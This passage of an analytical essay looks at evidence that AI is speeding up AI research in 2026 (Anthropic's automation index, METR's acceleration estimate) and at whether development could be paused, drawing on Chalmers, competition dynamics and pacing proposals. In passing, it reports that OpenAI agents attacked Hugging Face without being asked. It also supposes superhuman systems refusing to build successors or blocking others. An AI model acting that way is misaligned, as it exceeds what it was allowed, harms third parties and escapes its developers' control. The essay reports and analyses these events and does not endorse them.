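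The assumption about quality is harder to defend. Code that takes little effort to write may be hardly worth writing. A reader who replied to Kwa on the LessWrong forum described testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

In March 2026 Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its research employees, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of this kind provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate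 research before it can do all of it.

A test with a fixed goal avoids the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

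On this test, the models improved greatly in a year. However, Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already spent years making the code for large models efficient. In a July note, METR (2026) makes a similar criticism of tests of AI research in general. Most have no human comparison, or compare the model with a person who had only 8 or 40 hours. Agents may also do well on textbook problems without being able to improve highly optimised code at a leading company.

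Anthropic has also tried a more open-ended problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score runs from 0 per cent, where the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100 per cent, where it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed all their own experiments, reached 97 per cent. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. This shows that a company can buy a lot of research time cheaply when the goal is clear and a computer can score the result. It doesn't show that the agents were better researchers per hour, because they worked roughly ten times as many hours as two people do in a week. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer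 cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to try next is probably harder to automate. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated the best model's suggestion as better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

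These were moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. On 127 others, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Assuming all decisions are like one group or the other, more than about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be poor for a model with those scores to win more than half the time. The results show that the models' judgement has improved, but they give little reason to let a model direct the research.

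### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

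The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work Anthropic measured in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages. The article also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time.

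The rise in the share of tasks led by AI, from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, may have sped up research a great deal, a little or not at all. If those tasks used to take 26 per cent of people's time and now take none, and everything else takes as long as before, research goes 1.35 times faster. If AI also halves the time needed for work that took another 64 per cent, research goes 2.4 times faster. But if people still do the same 100 tasks at the same speed, and agents add 35 low-priority tasks that nobody used to do, AI leads 26 per cent of all the tasks without speeding up the original work.

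In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own figures, its agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work in the research organisation by mid-August. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

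eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 is the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, and doesn't mean that they could replace three researchers. An agent that runs all night on a mistaken assumption adds as much to the total as one that finishes a good experiment. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

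In August, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI says its computing power had also grown a lot since then, so some of the increase might have happened without AI agents. It doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to rise as fast as these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of people's time as AI does the rest.

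### Whether the models are improving faster

If AI is speeding up AI development as a whole, models should be improving faster than before. To test this, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score per model. According to the explanatory note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a statistical model estimates how difficult each test is and how capable each AI model is, so not every model has to take every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it. If models gained 10 points a year before the date and 15 points a year after it, progress has become 1.5 times as fast.

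Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration in AI progress rose during 2026. In July, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers and did not cross its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the September card for Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. In the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the figure at about 1.7 times.

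METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside check so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

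METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concludes that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but says it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Other reasonable ways of handling the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

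METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get the extra speed by increasing its training computing power faster than before. It guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but says this is very uncertain. If the guess is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

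Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up the research, though by how much is hard to determine.

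METR's finding is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one company, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up is growing. Two straight lines that meet in October 2025 can describe a company that changed speed once and has moved steadily since, or one whose speed rose continuously from 1 to 2.8 over the year, because the average would be 1.9 in both cases. The estimates rose from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 within a few months, but these differences are small compared with METR's margin of error, and Mowshowitz attributes the last increase to METR including unreleased models.

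Analysts could look for continuing acceleration by fitting curves as well as straight lines. Epoch AI compared both kinds of model in a study of trends in AI capabilities. It tested a straight line, a broken line (in which the rate of progress changes suddenly) and several curves, including a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. Feedback from AI improving AI should eventually produce one of the curves. But curves and broken lines can fit a few years of noisy data almost equally well, and the largest differences between them are in their forecasts.

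An earlier acceleration in AI progress is a reason for caution about crediting AI with the recent one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review of the evidence from spring 2026, Benjamin Todd notes that Epoch had already found a faster trend starting in early 2024. AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at that time, so it can hardly have caused the change. Progress in AI sometimes speeds up for ordinary reasons, such as a new training method.

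### How far computing power limits the gain

Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout, and METR found only that it didn't grow faster than before. The result therefore doesn't show what better software could achieve on a fixed number of computers, which is the case the simplest growth models describe.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025 came from extra computing power and half from better methods. If total progress is now 1.9 times its earlier rate and computing power still contributes 0.5, better methods must contribute 1.4, up from 0.5, so progress in methods would be 2.8 times as fast as before. If the company stopped buying computers, total progress would immediately fall from 1.9 to 1.4, and probably lower, because researchers need computers to test their methods.

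Researchers already seem to have more experiments than they have computing power to run. When OpenAI restricted work on one class of models in August 2026, its researchers turned to the same kind of training with other models, which within a week took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. Todd suggests watching the price of computing power. If algorithms improved quickly while the supply of chips grew slowly, each chip could do more valuable work and companies would pay more for it. In the spring he thought prices might be rising, although growing demand from ordinary customers would also raise them.

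According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

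Suppose people's answers were right, and a twelvefold gain in productivity made progress 1.7 times as fast. In the last section's economic model, *λ*, the exponent on research effort, would be only about 0.22, and ten times as much effort would make progress just 1.65 times as fast. If the same speedup came from only a twofold gain in productivity, *λ* would be about 0.78, and ten times as much effort would make progress about six times as fast. For growth to accelerate, *φ*, the effect of past progress on further progress, would have to exceed 0.78 in the first case but only 0.22 in the second.

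Set beside METR's result, large productivity figures are a reason to doubt that an explosion is approaching, though people often quote them as signs of one. They would mean that something other than researchers' effort, most likely computing power, was holding progress back. Smaller figures would leave more room for feedback. The comparison is rough, because help researchers received in October affects models the company will finish later, and the calculation assumes that each point on the index is the same percentage gain in capability.

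METR looked for such limits and saw no evidence of a major one in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within twelve months. It isn't confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the study. Anthropic removed much of the analysis from the published version, so outside readers can't see how METR weighed the limits against each other.

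### Disagreement over the figures

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had by then crossed an early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

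Mowshowitz goes further and calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He says that METR's results surprised him less than they surprised METR. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, based only on public models, one can argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress, but he thinks that the unreleased models rule this out.

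They make it less likely, but they don't remove the doubts about what the index measures. METR notes that the tests cover tasks that are easy to check, so the scores may exaggerate the real improvement. It also notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR adds that future progress could be faster than its estimate implies, because automating more kinds of research might speed it up further.

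Extrapolating to full self-improvement also assumes that AI will take over the work people still do. METR's interviewees said that AI advances research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR sees some signs that such contributions will soon play a larger role. Anthropic argues that this reliance on people may not matter much, because breakthroughs are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, the company expects "compounding acceleration", with each person steering more and more work.

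That conclusion is too strong if people continue to direct the research. Choosing directions would then be a bottleneck like those in the last section, and if it takes 5 per cent of the original working time, research can speed up at most 20 times. A twentyfold speed-up might be enough to produce superhuman intelligence within a few years, but it would be a one-time gain. Anthropic has already hit a smaller bottleneck of this kind, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

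Those who don't expect an intelligence explosion can't be confident either. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release. METR's access to Anthropic let it see more, but the public saw only part of that evidence.

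The measurements don't establish how far current methods can go. If a method's limit lies within the human range, faster research could reach that limit sooner. But people would also learn sooner that the method had stopped improving, and could start looking for another with much automated help. A faster pace therefore makes the decades that Chalmers allows for the extension step seem more likely to be enough.

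### What would tell the possibilities apart

The next year of scores should help distinguish between three possibilities. If Anthropic sped up once and stays at the new speed, it will make about 1.9 years' worth of its earlier progress between October 2026 and October 2027. If its speed rose steadily from 1 to 2.8 and keeps rising by the same amount each year, it will make about 3.7 years' worth. If the gain came from easy improvements that agents have now used up, the figure will fall back towards 1. A difference between 1.9 and 3.7 should be visible even with a margin of error as wide as METR's, provided the tests are still hard enough, because scores flatten as models approach full marks, whether or not the models are still improving.

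Scores alone won't show what causes any acceleration. The case that AI is speeding up its own improvement would be strongest if progress kept accelerating while growth in computing power slowed, and if companies with better internal models pulled further ahead of those with worse ones. If the automation index rose while models improved steadily, that would favour levelling off, because people would be automating more of the work without easing whatever limits the pace.

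Changes in the remaining human work would give an earlier signal. Claude's suggestions beat a researcher's strong decisions only about one time in five. If that figure rose towards a half, and Anthropic began to find work at AL5, human direction would start to limit the speed-up less. If it stayed near a fifth while agents wrote ever more code, the pace would increasingly depend on the people choosing the experiments.

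## Whether the step could be declined or prevented

The people who direct AI research could also decide to stop it. Chalmers's extension step allows for this with the words "absent defeaters". The step could therefore be true even if superhuman AI never arrives.

### Circumstances and motives

Chalmers assumes that anyone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are motivated enough and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. He uses "situational defeaters" for unfavourable circumstances and "motivational defeaters" for a lack of motivation to do the thing or a motive to prevent it.

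Disasters and shortages are situational obstacles. Chalmers can't rule out that a global war or a nanotechnology accident will end technological progress before superhuman AI arrives, or that AI systems will cause the disaster themselves. He is less worried about shortages of energy or money. A shortage of money may be a bigger risk now than when he wrote. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the AI build-out is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on it. If investors lost confidence, developers might have to delay training larger models for years, though they would still know how to do it.

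Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. As superhuman AI gets closer, most people may not want to create it, or governments may use laws, money or military force to prevent it. But he thinks prevention might not work forever, and that it is "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters.

Superhuman systems might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they realise that successors would be against their interests. They might stop others from building any, too. A believer in the intelligence explosion can reply that it takes only one superhuman system that strongly wants to create a more intelligent one. Chalmers accepts that this may be right if that system is the first, but if it comes later, existing systems may be able to control it.

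Superhuman machines can refuse only the amplification step, because the extension step is over by the time they exist. Human-level machines could refuse to help with the extension step, but their developers could retrain them or do more of the work themselves. Whether the extension step goes ahead therefore depends mainly on what people want.

### The argument from competition

Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether their government might try to prevent human-level or superhuman AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Axios reports the same fear among American companies and policymakers in 2026, with China as the rival, and describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company values the possible outcomes like this:

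| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 1 |
| It races | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains a point by racing. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

The conclusion depends on the payoff of 4 for racing while the rival slows down. If the company comes to believe that winning the race could be a disaster for itself as well, that payoff might fall to 2. The company then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or slows down. Each company would be willing to hold back if it could be sure that the others were too, so inspection is much more useful than it would be in a true prisoner's dilemma.

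Restraint is harder to maintain when more developers have to hold back. If ten developers could each build superhuman AI, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding back in any given year, the chance that all ten would hold back for ten years is about 0.6 per cent. With two developers, it is 36 per cent. If a well-enforced law raised each developer's yearly chance to 99.9 per cent, the chance that all ten would hold back for the decade would be about 90 per cent. So the argument from competition is strong against voluntary restraint by many separate companies, but much weaker against a rule that governments can enforce on all of them.

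### Inevitability and choice

Some writers claim that nothing can stop superhuman AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces such claims through several decades of writing about AI. Vinge argued in 1983 that the singularity was more certain than the technical process that would produce it. Ten years later he added competition as a reason, arguing that people had so much to gain that they would stop at nothing to be first. In 2021 Altman called the coming technological future "unstoppable".

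Fisher and Severini think such confidence relies on assumptions about history that no technical knowledge can prove. Companies and governments that think artificial general intelligence is inevitable also have a strong reason to race for it. Fisher and Severini write that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They are discussing machines that match or surpass people, not superintelligence, but a company that expects its rivals to have superhuman systems soon has the same reason to hurry.

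They don't measure how much of the race comes from the belief that superhuman AI is inevitable. Companies also train new models because customers pay for them, and would probably continue to do so even if everyone stopped talking about inevitability. A company that changes its mind alone achieves little while its rivals still believe, but the companies may still have a choice together. Drivers could likewise prevent a traffic jam by travelling at different times, though no single driver can prevent it. The head of an AI company who says that superhuman AI is inevitable may therefore be wrong, even if his company can't prevent it alone.

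### Two technologies that people held back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976, and by 1978 researchers had used the technique to make human insulin.

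People have refrained from cloning human beings for much longer. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a Chinese team announced in 2018 that it had cloned monkeys, so cloning a person is probably possible. Dozens of countries forbid it, and there is no credible evidence that anyone has done it.

The pause in recombinant DNA research closely resembles the pause some AI researchers now want. The scientists doing the work asked for it, it covered only certain experiments, and they used the time to write safety rules. But it was short, and the industry that would profit from the technique had barely begun, whereas AI companies already have investors, customers and close rivals.

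Human cloning shows that people can leave a capacity unused for decades. But a country that forbids cloning loses almost nothing to one that allows it, whereas superhuman AI would have enormous commercial and military value. Cloning is also easier to define, because a person is either a clone or not. AI developers would approach superhuman intelligence through a series of useful products, and might disagree about which of them were superhuman.

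### Calls to prohibit and calls to slow down

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it, according to the text quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatories, including eight Nobel laureates and some researchers at the leading AI companies.

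The signatories asked for a ban with conditions for lifting it, so it wouldn't necessarily be permanent. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans". On that reading, the ban would allow a machine slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent person, so it would block the amplification step but not the extension step.

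In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a more cautious statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but didn't call for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI endorsed the request, saying that the world would need to pace AI at some point. Altman, who had called the future unstoppable five years earlier, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

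In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would help rivals trust each other, because each company could learn whether the others were keeping their promises.

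Amodei did not sign a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. He said the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, so researchers could not have made good use of the extra time. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, supported the new proposal.

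Governments were less receptive than the companies. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development". These reactions would be expected if the argument from competition is right. They matter more than the companies' support because only governments could enforce a limit on everyone.

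### What the companies did

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced a pause. The Indian Express reports that training of GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest model, stopped for just over two weeks before OpenAI released it to a limited group of users. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards.

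Limiting who can use a finished model does less to prevent the extension step than pausing training, because the developer can still use the model in its own research. The extension step would still have happened even if a superhuman system were running only inside its developer's offices.

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It did not wait for rivals to do the same, which counts against the idea that no company can slow down alone. Its shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, though one day's share price is weak evidence of what investors think of the delay. Anthropic also released two new frontier models that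 month, and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models too, according to the same report.

Competition may even encourage some restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Almost every time, he says, those companies soon became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

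### Delays and permanent stops

Chalmers allows decades for this step, so a delay of six weeks, about 0.6 per cent of twenty years, makes almost no difference. Even Amodei's extra year or two would fit easily within that time.

He also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last and couldn't begin without the previous one's help, a hundredfold gain would take 49 generations. That would include about twelve years of waiting at 90 days each, but less than two years at 14 days. The rule could therefore greatly slow the amplification step. It would delay the extension step much less, because that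 step might need only one more generation, which people could keep working on during the wait.

Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it is undesirable because AI could bring great benefits, because he believes people can build it safely, and because authoritarian states must not build it first. These reasons don't show that a stop is impossible, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be safe. The threat from other countries is a serious reason not to stop alone, but a weaker reason to reject an agreement that includes them. The United States and China have begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds.

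The pauses of 2026 are evidence that companies can delay, sometimes alone and at some loss to themselves. They are little evidence about whether companies could stop permanently, because no leading company has tried. Common Dreams reports that a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control". That description could cover a machine that is less intelligent than its operators but beyond their control, and might leave out a more intelligent one that they could control.

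American AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders want a law on AI. Trump could veto it, and they would need two-thirds of each house to override him. If the law did pass, it still would not bind developers in China.
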